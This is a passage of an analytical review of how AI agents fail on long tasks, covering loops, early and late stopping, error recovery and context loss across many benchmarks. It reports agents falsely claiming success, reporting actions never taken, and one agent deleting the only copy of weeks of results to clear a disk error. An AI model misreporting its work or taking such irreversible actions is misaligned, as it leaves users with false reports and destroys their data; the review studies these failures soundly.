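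The small models also fail more often, so the difference in failures with repetition is larger as a share of all runs than as a share of failed runs. Qwen3.5-9B failed about 58% of its attempts, and GLM-5.2 failed between 20% and 27%, depending on the set of runs. Even if both had repeated steps in the same share of their failures, Qwen3.5-9B would have had two to three times as many failures with repetition per attempt.

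Suvarna and colleagues added a category for loops that begin after an agent fills its context window. The agent then proposes a supposedly new approach that is logically the same as one that already failed. Such loops appeared in at most 2.8% of failed runs in their main scaffold. Many of these tasks probably did not fill the models' 256,000-token windows, so the problem could be more common with smaller windows or longer tasks.

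In one part of the joint test, agents sometimes kept calling a tool that no longer existed. Evaluators had removed either the Python tool or the command-line tools but left them in the agents' instructions. The agents usually found a workaround, such as running Python from the command line. Without the Python tool, token use on the InterCode tasks rose 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F, while success fell only slightly. Those increases include tokens used to find and apply workarounds, so repeated calls to the missing tool account for only part of them.

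Saved memories, like instructions, can be out of date. *The World Won't Stay Still* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated shopping and airline systems whose tools changed between versions. Agents that could draw on their experience of earlier versions often made fewer tool calls, but they also completed less of the task.

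## Stopping too early and stopping too late

Even agents that avoid loops often misjudge when to end a run. In METR's sample, GPT-4 1106 abandoned the task too early in 8 failed runs and o1 did so in 16, even as looping nearly disappeared. By 2026, evaluators were finding agents that stopped with the work half done and agents that kept going long after they had finished, sometimes on the same benchmark.

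### Four mistakes about when to stop

Figures for premature stopping usually combine three behaviours. An agent may give up on a feasible task because it looks impossible or too hard. It may falsely report success, which is worse for the user because nobody knows that work remains. Or it may pause to ask a question in a run with no user to answer. An agent stops too late when it continues after the work is done, or after it has lost any realistic chance of finishing.

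The harm a pause does depends on the scaffold. An agent usually ends a run by calling a finish tool. If the model instead writes an ordinary message with no tool call, many scaffolds hand control to the user. A user who is present can reply "yes, carry on" and lose only a few seconds, but in an unattended test the agent's message can end the run.

Chat training probably explains much of the pausing. Developers train chat models largely on conversations in which the model writes one fairly short reply and a person responds. If someone asks for a large piece of work, the model may do well to finish the first part and check that it is on the right track, and raters reward this. But a model with that habit will also tend to end its turn after an hour of work on a task that needs ten hours.

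Giving up can come from the same training, since developers also want chat models to admit when they can't do something. Reinforcement learning can add to the tendency if the developer penalises long runs to save computing power. Suppose success adds 1 to the reward and each step subtracts 0.001. An agent with a 10% chance of succeeding after 150 more steps can expect 0.10 − 0.15 = −0.05 from continuing and 0 from quitting, so training would teach it to quit. Without a penalty for steps, one more check can only help, so training favours late stopping.

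False reports of success often occur because the agent writes its own test, and the test contains the same misunderstanding as the work.

### Early evidence from WebArena and PaperBench

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested agents on 812 tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop and a discussion forum. A few tasks were impossible, and the prompt instructed agents to say so. With that instruction, GPT-4 called 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible. The researchers then removed the instruction and reran the tasks.

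| GPT-4's success on | With the instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 11.7% | 14.4% |
| Feasible tasks | 8.6% | 13.0% |
| Impossible tasks | 77.8% | 44.4% |

One line in the prompt therefore caused some of the giving up. But removing it raised GPT-4's success rate on feasible tasks by only 4.4 percentage points, so GPT-4 would have failed most of the feasible tasks it had called impossible anyway. It also became much worse at recognising tasks that really were impossible.

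Stopping too early made a bigger difference in *PaperBench* (2025), by Starace, Jaffe and colleagues. In this benchmark, agents try to reproduce the results of AI research papers by writing the code and running the experiments. They had hours to work, but most models stopped early, saying they had either finished or met a problem they couldn't solve. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception. Starace and colleagues built a second scaffold with no option to end early and an instruction to work step by step. With this scaffold, o1's score rose from 13.2% to 24.4%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 21.0% to 16.1%.

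Claude wasn't stopping early, so it had little to gain from the new scaffold, and the new prompts may have suited it less well. Because the scaffold changed both the prompts and the option to stop, the experiment can't show how much each change mattered. But an evaluator who used only the first scaffold would have underestimated what o1 could score by almost half, and would have ranked the two models in the wrong order for anyone using the second.

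### Three models on NL2Repo-Bench

*NL2Repo-Bench* (Ding, Long and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a long specification and an empty folder and asked them to write a complete Python library. The benchmark had 104 tasks and no limit on the number of turns. Hidden tests from the original library determined the score. The agents below all ran in OpenHands, a widely used open-source scaffold.

| Model | Called finish before turn 100 | Never called finish | Average turns | Tests passed |
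|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 49.0% | 46.2% | 70 | 13.8% |
| GPT-5 | 13.4% | 84.5% | 78 | 21.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 1.9% | 181 | 37.0% |

The columns measure how a run ended, not how much work was left, so these three results don't directly show whether agents still stop too early. Ding and colleagues found that GPT-5 often set up part of the library and then waited for someone to tell it to continue, which counts as never finishing, as does running out of time. Qwen3-Thinking more often called the finish tool and claimed to be done. The researchers suggest that it became confident in the code by reasoning about it rather than testing it, which is plausible, but they didn't test this explanation.

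Claude Sonnet 4's 0% is also less impressive than it looks. It called finish on about 102 of the 104 tasks, but its library passed all the tests on only five. In roughly 97 runs, then, it stopped with something still wrong, though after doing a lot more work. The 100-turn cutoff identifies agents that stop quickly, and a small library might not need 100 turns.

Despite its short runs, GPT-5 scored close to Kimi K2, an open model that averaged 275 turns. The pauses probably did lower GPT-5's score, because when Ding and colleagues varied the turn limit for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude's score rose steadily between 50 and 200 turns and then levelled off. An easy way to measure GPT-5's loss would be to reply "continue" automatically whenever it paused. The main experiment allowed no reply after the opening instruction.

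### False reports of success in 2026

Several of the 2026 studies recorded both when agents stopped and what they claimed when they did. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 51 tasks, each of which was to install the software behind a published paper on a fresh machine. A hidden check then ran a small version of an experiment from the paper. Five models attempted each task once, again in OpenHands, and 181 of the 255 runs failed. The agent itself ended 102 of the failed runs, and the other 79 hit a time or step limit.

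Each agent also had to write a report stating whether the setup was a success, a partial success or a failure. The next table covers all the runs that agents ended themselves, including the ones that passed.

| Model | Runs the agent ended | Passed | Failed, reported success | Failed, reported partial success | Failed, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 31 | 19 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 25 | 20 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
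| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28 | 13 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 32 | 4 | 11 | 12 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 45 | 3 | 17 | 20 | 5 |

Wang and colleagues count 92 of the 102 reports as mismatches with the hidden check. Of these, 60 are clear false claims and 32 are reports of partial success, many of which were probably honest. In one of the partial reports, GPT-5.4-Mini was installing a storage system from 2011 and couldn't get the old code to compile. It fixed the easy parts, said that the setup was only partial and stopped. GPT-5.3-Codex solved the same task by writing a 52-line compatibility file and changing eight other files, so GPT-5.4-Mini did give up, but it didn't make a false claim.

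The three strongest models ended 32 failed runs themselves, and reported success in all of them. The two weaker models sometimes gave up and sometimes wrongly claimed to be done. If this pattern holds more widely, the premature stops that remain as models improve will be harder for users to notice.

The strong models had usually tested something. In one case, GPT-5.3-Codex had to install AdaLoRA, an efficient method for fine-tuning language models. It installed the AdaLoRA package, ran it on a toy model and reported success. The hidden check ran the paper's real training script, which the agent had never tried, and the script crashed at once because another package was missing.

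The prompt contributed to this. Its instructions were to run a simple test such as a small demo, not to run the full experiments, and to call the finish tool as soon as the setup was complete or the agent was blocked. An agent could follow these instructions reasonably and still fail. The 60 false reports are good evidence that agents' own checks were too weak for the hidden standard, but weaker evidence that agents would do the same if asked to test thoroughly.

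*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) avoids some of this problem because its agents had a clearer goal. Each agent helped a simulated patient obtain care, for example by finding out which insurer pays for a walker, getting a prescription and ordering the walker. Fourteen models each attempted 47 cases three times, with a limit of 150 actions per run. Of the 1,053 runs that did not reach all the required outcomes, 744 (71%) ended because the agent called finish before the work was done, and only 219 reached the limit.

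Only 3% of the early finishes came before the agent had carried out any operation that could change the case. Most of the agents that finished early also didn't clearly claim to be done. Reviewers found 717 final reports that clearly claimed completion, and 233 of those claims (32%) were false. Even if all 233 came from early finishes, they would account for less than a third of the 744. The rest either admitted that work remained or mixed finished and unfinished work in a way the reviewers didn't count. The first two reviewers agreed only moderately (kappa 0.48), so the boundaries between these categories are uncertain.

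Vasudevan and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5's claims of completion were right 88% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5's only 30% of the time. Opus 5's claims were right more often mostly because it completed 81.6% of its cases, while Haiku 4.5 completed 13.5%. A claim of completion was stronger evidence when it came from Haiku 4.5, multiplying the odds that the case was complete by about 2.7, compared with about 1.7 for Opus 5.

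In many cases, agents that stopped with work unfinished seem not to have known what to do next. When Vasudevan and colleagues gave Gemini 3.7 Flash a route that they had verified in advance, the share of its runs that reached every outcome without breaking a rule rose from 29.8% to 91.5%. For Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, the share rose from 44.0% to 97.2%. But a route also lists everything that remains to be done, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agents improved because they knew how to continue or because they knew the work wasn't finished.

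The rate of false success also varies a lot with the setting. Vasudevan and colleagues cite work by Advani (2026) on τ²-bench, a successor to the τ-bench customer-service tests. False success made up 45–48% of failures in versions where only the agent could act on the system, but 3% in a version where the simulated customer could act too. This may be because a customer who has to restart their own phone can notice that it still doesn't work.

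### Carrying on after the work is done

*Termination Lag* (Cim, Topcu and Kandemir, 2026) measured late stopping by saving the agent's code after every step and later testing each version. The tasks came from SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks in which agents fix real bugs in open-source software. The agents never saw the benchmark's tests. The score is the share of the agent's steps that came after the first correct version. An agent that had a correct fix at step 20 and stopped at step 50 would score 60%.

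| Model and benchmark | Median steps after first correct fix | Median share of run | First edit already correct | Correct fix later lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, Verified | 16 | 35% | 82% | 1% |
| Qwen3-Coder, Multilingual | 18 | 37% | 66% | 8% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Verified | 57 | 60% | 70% | 5% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Multilingual | 56 | 54% | 48% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Verified | 6 | 36% | 80% | 4% |
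| Claude Haiku 5.5, Verified | 10 | 54% | not reported | not reported |

The middle two columns cover runs that ended in success, and the last two cover runs that had a correct fix at some point. Agents spent roughly half to two thirds of the extra steps on verification, such as running tests, and much of the rest on reading files. Most of the models are small. The result also held in a second, simpler scaffold, where Qwen3-Coder's median share was 37%.

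These percentages overstate the waste. The researchers knew which version was correct because they had the tests, while the agent had to check its work to find out. Some of that checking was clearly worthwhile, because an agent that always submitted its first edit would have failed more than half of the Multilingual tasks on which Laguna-XS.2 reached a correct fix.

Checking can also do harm when it leads to further edits. Suppose the current fix is correct with probability p, more work repairs a wrong fix with probability r, and more work ruins a correct one with probability b. Continuing improves the chance of success if (1 − p)r > pb. If p is 70% and r is 10%, continuing adds 3 percentage points through repairs. It loses 0.7 points if b is 1%, so the agent should continue, but 5.6 points if b is 8%, so it should stop. Cim and colleagues found that between 1% and 8% of runs that reached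 a correct fix ended without one, so either choice could be right depending on the model and the tasks, even before counting the cost of the extra work.

Agents are also slow to abandon runs that are going to fail. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded complete runs by five models and then replayed them turn by turn, asking the same model each time whether it could still finish and how much more budget it would need. In failed runs, after using 60% of the budget, the models still said more than 70% of the time that they could finish. They tended to recognise failure only in the last fifth. Stopping as soon as the model declared the task impossible would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens used in failed runs. It would also have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some of those declarations were wrong and would have stopped runs prematurely.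 Some users would gladly accept that loss in exchange for the savings.

### Cured, displaced or overcorrected?

Only one narrow form of premature stopping has a plausible fix date. Zhou and colleagues reported in July 2023 that GPT-4 gave up on feasible tasks. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet already stood out in PaperBench for not stopping early, and Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, neither stopped quickly nor waited for a user in NL2Repo-Bench. This suggests that the fix took roughly 15 to 22 months for Claude models. The estimate doesn't apply to all models, since GPT-5 came out after both and still paused constantly. It also compares results from completely different tasks, and nobody in these studies ran GPT-4 and a 2026 model on the same tasks and labelled how every run ended.

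Some of the failure has changed form. GPT-4 would declare a task impossible on WebArena. The strongest agents in DeployBench instead worked for a while, ran a test that was too weak and declared success. More of the work gets done this way, but the result can be worse for a user who relies on the final report.

Overcorrection fits the evidence less well. If developers had just trained agents to persist for longer, late stopping should have replaced early stopping, but the two occur together. In DeployBench, agents ended 102 runs too soon, but in 15 of the 74 successful runs they had a working installation and were still going when they hit a limit. Agents seem to be bad at telling whether they have finished. Persistence alone doesn't fix that, because it makes agents stop too early less often and too late more often, much as happened with GPT-4 when Zhou and colleagues deleted the line about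 impossible tasks.

### How scaffolds can help

The simplest scaffold fix is to prevent the agent from stopping. The scaffold can remove the finish tool, as in PaperBench, or answer every attempt to stop with an instruction to continue. This works best on a model that stops with a lot of useful work left. It can waste money on a model that has finished, and it gives the agent more chances to break something. A prompt that tells the agent not to give up has similar effects, but the agent can ignore it more easily. Prompts can also make agents work for too long. Cim and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Weinberger and Hozez in which prompts that asked for certainty led coding agents to do extra verification.

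A completion checklist addresses how an agent judges whether its work is finished. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes agents that looked at a partly built web application, saw that earlier sessions had made progress and declared the job done. Anthropic first had another agent write a file of more than 200 required features, all marked as failing. Each later session worked on one feature and could edit the file only to change that feature's status. Even then, agents marked features as complete without testing them properly until Anthropic told them to try each one in a browser, as a user would.

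The quality of a task list matters more than having one. In NL2Repo-Bench, GPT-5 devoted a larger share of its tool calls to a task tracker than any other model did, and it still stopped and waited. But when Ding and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 the hidden tests, its score rose from 40.2% to 59.4% and its number of perfect libraries from 3 to 18. An agent with the real tests knows exactly what remains to be done, but the tests also help it a great deal with writing the code, so not all of the gain came from better stopping. Few real users can supply such tests in advance.

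A separate checker is another model, or another copy of the same one, that examines the work before the scaffold accepts it. Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026) recommends this because agents tend to praise their own work, and a separate checker is easier to make sceptical than an agent is to make self-critical. Asking the same agent to review its work at the end seems to do less. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 800 runs of scientific research tasks that included a final self-review. Agents with every combination of model and scaffold still failed to check their reports against what they had found. The checker also needs the right test. A second model that ran the same toy example as GPT-5.3-Codex would also have approved the AdaLoRA installation, so Wang and colleagues recommend deriving the final check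 from the paper's own experiment.

None of these fixes helps much if the agent can't do the task. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine Claude and GPT-5 models on 88 puzzles in which the agent has to work out what a compiled program does. Agents often recovered the program's structure but then got stuck trying to understand its logic. Larger budgets, more persistence and more reasoning effort rescued few of the failed runs.

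## Recovering from mistakes

In 2023, agents could recover from some mistakes, mostly when an error message showed what was wrong. By late 2026, the strongest models recovered from most mistakes of that kind, but they still often missed mistakes that produced no error message.

### The arithmetic of recovery

Suppose an agent makes a mistake at each step with probability p and recovers from each mistake with probability q. A step does lasting damage only if the agent makes a mistake and then fails to recover, which has probability p(1 − q). If the steps are independent and a single unrecovered mistake ruins the run, the chance of success over n steps is:

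success = (1 − p(1 − q))^n

With p at 0.02, an agent makes about four mistakes in a 200-step run. Its chance of success depends heavily on q.

| Recovery probability q | Success over 200 steps | Run length at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 34 steps |
| 0.5 | 13% | 69 steps |
| 0.9 | 67% | 346 steps |
| 0.95 | 82% | 693 steps |

If an agent makes mistakes at rate p and recovers from a fraction q of them, its rate of unrecovered mistakes is p(1 − q). Raising q from 0.9 to 0.95 halves that rate, as would halving p. Success rates alone therefore can't show whether a newer agent makes fewer mistakes or recovers from more of them.

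*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives how the length of task an agent can manage depends on its accuracy per step, assuming it cannot recover from mistakes. If the agent gets each step right with probability a, its success rate falls to s after about ln(s)/ln(a) steps. At 99% accuracy per step, success falls to 50% after 69 steps, and at 99.5% after 138. This gain of half a percentage point would be easy to overlook on a test of single steps, but it doubles the length of task the agent can manage.

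The formula treats all mistakes alike, although some are much easier to recover from than others. Suppose nine in ten mistakes trigger an error message, and the agent recovers from 99% of these but never notices the mistakes without one. It would succeed in about 65% of 200-step runs. Perfect recovery from the mistakes with error messages would raise that only to 67%, because more than 90% of the mistakes the agent fails to recover from are ones it never noticed.

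### Is the risk of failure constant?

In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord applied similar reasoning to METR's time horizons. He proposed that an agent has a roughly constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a skilled person. Its success rate would then fall exponentially with task length, with the 50% horizon as the half-life. An agent with a one-hour horizon would complete 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks.

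If this account is right, the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, of the 50% horizon. This ratio can be checked against METR's original estimates for two Claude models.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted | 80% horizon estimated by METR | Estimated ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min | 0.09 |

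The prediction is close for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, given how uncertain these estimates are, but more than three times too high for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 could do half of all tasks nearly five hours long, but it failed more short tasks than that success rate would imply under a constant risk of failure.

*5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, an essay by a contributor to METR's time-horizon study, accepts that random failures are part of the explanation but disputes that their rate is constant. When researchers fit a failure rate that can vary to the data, it falls as the task goes on. A standard formula for the chance of success with such a rate is exp(−(t/λ)^k), where t is the task's length and λ sets the scale. The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls with length if k is below 1. The horizons in the table imply a k of about 0.8 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.5 for Opus 4.5. At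 0.5, the failure rate per minute after 100 minutes would be about a third of the rate after 10. These values are rough because each is calculated from only two points on a curve that METR had already fitted.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce a falling failure rate even if agents got no better at recovering later in a run. METR's data compare tasks of different lengths, not different moments in the same run. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of the tasks and eight hours on the other half. Its failure rate is constant throughout each task, but its overall 80% horizon is 20 minutes and its 50% horizon is 91 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. The essay notes that models have different horizons in different domains, which makes this explanation plausible.

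An equal improvement in recovery on every task wouldn't explain the difference between the two Claude models either. If p(1 − q) halved on every task, both horizons would double and their ratio would stay the same. Opus 4.5 must have improved much more on some tasks than on others. According to the essay, long tasks may also need more judgement, specialised knowledge or time planning, in which case agents could fail at them without accumulating mistakes.

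*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers and concluded that failure compounds non-linearly as tasks lengthen. The recovery formula predicts this even when p and q stay constant, so the finding doesn't show that mistakes make later mistakes more likely. To test that, researchers have to change what the model sees of its earlier steps.

### When mistakes lead to more mistakes

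Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that matched common five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the new total. Most models almost never made a mistake on the first turn. But within 15 turns, Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen and Gemma models in this part of the study, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

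The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, making a chosen share of them wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. An answer counted as correct if the model added the new number properly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the invented mistakes did not directly lower the score.

Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. It probably has the same cause as looping, in that a history full of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely. Some of the decline had a different cause, because smaller models lost accuracy by turn 100 even when the whole history was correct. That loss nearly disappeared in models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. But these models were still less accurate when the history contained mistakes,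 so increasing model size alone did not fix self-conditioning.

Reasoning models did much better. At turn 100, Qwen3 models that "think" before answering were about as accurate whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for a correct answer instead of a likely continuation. However, the setup also removed their reasoning from earlier turns, and in the reasoning that remained they did not refer to their earlier answers. A non-reasoning model also improved when Sinha and colleagues showed it only its most recent turns. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of training from the effect of seeing less of the earlier turns.

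Telling models to verify the previous total at each turn, and recalculate it if necessary, was less effective. Gemma models that reasoned step by step improved at first, but the checks filled their context windows sooner and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

Reasoning models could also do far more additions within a single turn. At 80% accuracy, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. GPT-5's rate of uncorrected mistakes, p(1 − q) in the recovery formula, was only about 0.01% per addition. Since the test scored only the final sum, GPT-5 may have made very few mistakes or caught most of them as it reasoned.

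Adding numbers is much simpler than real work, and an agent on a real task can't always discard its history. Sinha and colleagues also reviewed annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% resembled self-conditioning, but their criteria were broad and included agents that misjudged their progress or blamed the wrong cause. Rahman and colleagues found that wrong steps cluster in real runs, but a difficult stretch of the task or one false belief could also cause this. *5 Hypotheses* doubts that simple self-conditioning explains failures on long tasks, for much the same reason it doubts a constant failure rate.

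### Errors that a tool reports

In *Claw-Eval* (2026), Ye, Liu and colleagues measured how often agents got stuck on obvious errors. They gave 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, three attempts at each of 161 office-style tasks, such as sorting email and coordinating calendars. All three attempts failed in 648 of the 2,254 model-task pairs, and another model sorted these cases by main cause.

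| Main cause | Share of the 648 persistent failures |
|---|---|
| Acted on an assumption without reading the data supplied | 21.9% |
| Made a valid call with a wrong value, such as the wrong recipient | 17.6% |
| Followed the right procedure but produced inadequate content | 17.6% |
| Misunderstood the instructions | 15.6% |
| Declared completion with required steps never attempted | 14.2% |
| Hit a tool error and never got past it | 8.2% |
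| Reported an action that it had not carried out | 2.5% |
| Chose the wrong tool | 2.5% |

Unrecovered tool errors account for about 53 of the persistent failures, or 2.4% of all combinations. This rate may be low partly because the agents encountered few errors, since none were deliberately added to these tasks. The count also excludes agents that recovered on only some attempts.

In a second experiment, Ye and colleagues made errors much more common by disrupting up to 60% of calls to the simulated services. Of the disrupted calls, 70% returned an error, such as "too many requests", and the rest were only slow. The usual remedy is to try again, but a few retries may not be enough at the 60% level. About 42% of calls then return an error, so an agent that tries a call at most three times has a 7% chance of never getting through on that call. Over 14 calls, the chance that at least one never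 gets through is about 66%. With five tries per call, it falls to 17%.

As disruptions increased, the share of tasks that a model passed at least once in three attempts hardly changed, but the share it passed all three times fell by up to 24 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 held up best, with its three-pass share falling from 70.8% to 56.5%. The agents could usually recover but didn't do so on every attempt, and Ye and colleagues conclude that errors damage consistency more than peak ability. Some of that difference is arithmetic. If the chance of passing a single attempt drops from 90% to 80%, the chance of passing at least once in three attempts drops only from 99.9% to 99.2%, while the chance of passing all three drops from 73% to 51%.

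Over a longer run, agents have more time to recover. *ASIWorld* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put 14 agents into the same online survival game for seven hours. They had to find food, make tools, build shelters and fight monsters. Each agent used a different model in the same scaffold, Claude Code, and could write programs to control its character.

Every agent that ran out of food eventually found some and ate, and every agent that tried to build in a forbidden place eventually found a permitted one. All but one of the agents that ran short of materials or lost a fight later completed an item or won another fight. But some needed many attempts. MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a model from Xiaomi, received 468 rejections for invalid building sites, and only seven of its commands to place a building succeeded.

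An agent that succeeds after many failed attempts counts as having recovered in ASIWorld, because the game sets no limit on failed attempts. Outside a game, hundreds of rejected requests might lock an account or use up the budget. Stronger agents revised their programs after a rejection, while weaker ones often just kept trying. The probability of recovery therefore depends on how many attempts an agent can make.

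### Errors that nothing reports

Some of the same agents left out useful steps when no error prompted them. Five finished all 37 pieces of a shelter while the game displayed a counter of their progress. The building guide also described a door lock, which needed only two pieces of wood and one stone. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 4 Argon and Meta's Muse Wonder fitted one, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra moved on to other things when the counter reached 37.

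Lin and colleagues attribute the missing locks to agents overlooking details over a long run, though an agent might have decided that a lock wasn't worth the effort. Leaving equipment slots empty is harder to defend. Twelve of the 14 agents filled at most two of their character's five slots, and many entered dungeons without full armour and got stuck on the first or second floor. Claude Opus 5.5 filled all five slots, reached the fifth floor and defeated two bosses. But there was only one seven-hour session, so chance may have strongly affected any one agent's choices.

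In some Claw-Eval tasks, the tools all work normally but the supplied information is faulty. Retrying a call returns the same faulty information, so the agent has to notice the problem itself.

| Problem in the task | What the agent had to notice | Models that passed all three attempts, of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| An email says to notify "Manager Zhang" | The contact list has three people named Zhang | 3 |
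| A help article recommends a program for connecting to the office network | Another article says the company is replacing it | 2 |
| A to-do list has deadlines on several days | The calendar shows those days as already taken | 0 |
| A scheduled report failed because the disk was full | Someone had disabled the clean-up job by mistake | 10 |

Nine models scored zero on every attempt at the first task because they emailed one of the three Zhangs without asking which one. The models did best on the last task, where a help article connected the full disk with the disabled clean-up job. These examples don't show how common such mistakes are in ordinary work, because Ye and colleagues chose them to illustrate different faults, and they are among the tasks that best separate strong models from weak ones. The breakdown of persistent failures is better evidence of how common the mistakes are. Unread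 data and wrong values in valid calls together caused 39.5% of those failures, nearly five times as many as unrecovered tool errors.

The most detailed record of unnoticed mistakes comes from Rahman and colleagues, who classified 6,967 mistakes in software-engineering and computer-use runs. In 84.1% of the failed runs, the final step looked correct on its own, so checking only that step would not have revealed the failure. But a step picked at random would usually look correct too. Judging by how often wrong steps follow correct steps and other wrong steps, only about 5% of software-engineering steps and 11% of computer-use steps are wrong.

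In the study, agents never acknowledged their first mistake in 38.5% of the runs that contained one. When agents did notice a mistake, an error message had usually alerted them, and they caught it unprompted in only about one run in seven. Two language models made these judgements from the agents' written reasoning, so an agent that noticed a mistake without writing about it would count as unaware.

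Noticing a mistake did not ensure that an agent recovered from it. Software-engineering agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time. Computer-use agents, which worked in a command-line terminal, usually noticed theirs but solved the task only 19% of the time. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. Software tests reveal mistakes that the agent missed and confirm when it has fixed them, and the terminal tasks provided less of this feedback. The terminal tasks may also have been harder. The researchers describe their findings on recovery as directional because the samples were small.

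These figures can't be used directly in the recovery formula. Rahman and colleagues count an agent as having recovered if it solved the whole task, which happened in 30.5% of runs with a mistake. If each run contained three independent mistakes and the agent had to recover from all of them, that rate would imply a q of about 0.67 per mistake. But many later mistakes resulted from earlier ones, so the true value may be lower. Nearly three quarters of the runs were terminal tasks, which lower the overall figure.

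Other models can't yet reliably find an agent's mistakes for it. When six frontier models read complete failed runs and tried to identify the first mistake, the best found the exact step in 26.8% of software-engineering runs and 32.3% of terminal runs. Scout, a small model that Rahman and colleagues trained on human labels, did better. When it chose among several finished runs on Terminal-Bench 2.0, success rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. That gain came from selecting a good run rather than helping an agent recover during a bad one.

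Some mistakes cannot be undone even if the agent notices them. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their runs, of which 75% were irreversible. In one case, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of weeks of experimental results. The deletion cleared the disk-space error without triggering a new one, and the benchmark scored the run as solved.

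### How much had improved by late 2026

By 2026 the strongest models could usually recover from reported errors, at least when they were able to try again. Even they didn't recover every time, and weaker models still wasted many attempts. METR's readers had the impression that the improvement began with GPT-4o, which would date its start to May 2024, about a year after the first complaints about agents. But none of these studies compared recoveries by a 2023 agent and a 2026 agent on the same tasks, so it is hard to say how long the improvement took.

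By September 2025, one family of reasoning models no longer showed self-conditioning, but only on the adding task and with its earlier reasoning removed. This result is too narrow to give a date for a general fix.

The 2026 studies show that unreported mistakes were still common, so this failure has no repair date. The studies don't compare successive models closely enough to show whether such mistakes were becoming rarer. More reliable tests could let agents see some of them, as tests already do in software engineering. Tests could catch a wrong calculation or a missing file, provided that someone knew what to test for. They would have come too late for the deleted experiment, because the agent needed to check for another copy before deleting it.

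## Losing information over long runs

Context loss has three causes: the history outgrows the window and the scaffold cuts part of it, a summary leaves something out, or the model fails to use a fact that is still in the prompt. By late 2026, developers had largely solved the problem of histories outgrowing the window. In the most recent detailed tests, models working on complicated tasks still often failed to use facts in their prompts. The damage from summaries is hard to judge because developers have published little about what their summaries leave out.

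### The arithmetic of forgetting

If each step adds 500 tokens to the history, the basic GPT-4's 8,000-token context window in 2023 holds 16 steps, and a 200,000-token window holds 400. The instructions and the model's next reply also use some of that space. A single web page or long file can take up 5,000 tokens, and if every step adds that much, the larger window holds only 40 steps.

Compaction replaces the earlier history with a short summary so that the run can continue. If each compaction keeps a particular detail with probability 0.95, the detail has a 0.95^10, or about 60%, chance of surviving ten compactions. An agent that needs five such details has about an 8% chance of still having all of them. For one detail to have a 95% chance of surviving all ten, each compaction would have to keep it about 99.5% of the time. These figures assume that losses are independent. Real summaries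 probably keep the goal almost every time but lose small details much sooner, which causes problems when a detail that looked unimportant turns out to matter.

A longer window reduces these losses too, because the scaffold compacts less often. The tenth compaction comes after 142 steps with an 8,000-token window and 1,000-token summaries, and after 3,820 steps with a 200,000-token window and 10,000-token summaries.

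An agent can also fail to use information that is still in its context. HORIZON, the benchmark from Wang and colleagues' *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, includes this failure among its categories. In one example from the paper, a user tells a database agent never to touch the payments tables. Much later, the agent proposes deleting an index on those tables, although the instruction is still in its history. If an agent follows such an instruction 98% of the time, and the instruction matters on 20 occasions, the agent has about a 67% chance of following it every time. A longer context window doesn't raise that 98%, and may lower it by surrounding the instruction with more text.

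To tell the causes apart, an evaluator has to look at the exact prompt the model received when it made the mistake. If the fact is missing from that prompt, the scaffold or a summary removed it, and if it is there, the model failed to use it. A transcript of the whole run isn't enough, because it contains text the model could no longer see.

### Making room for longer histories

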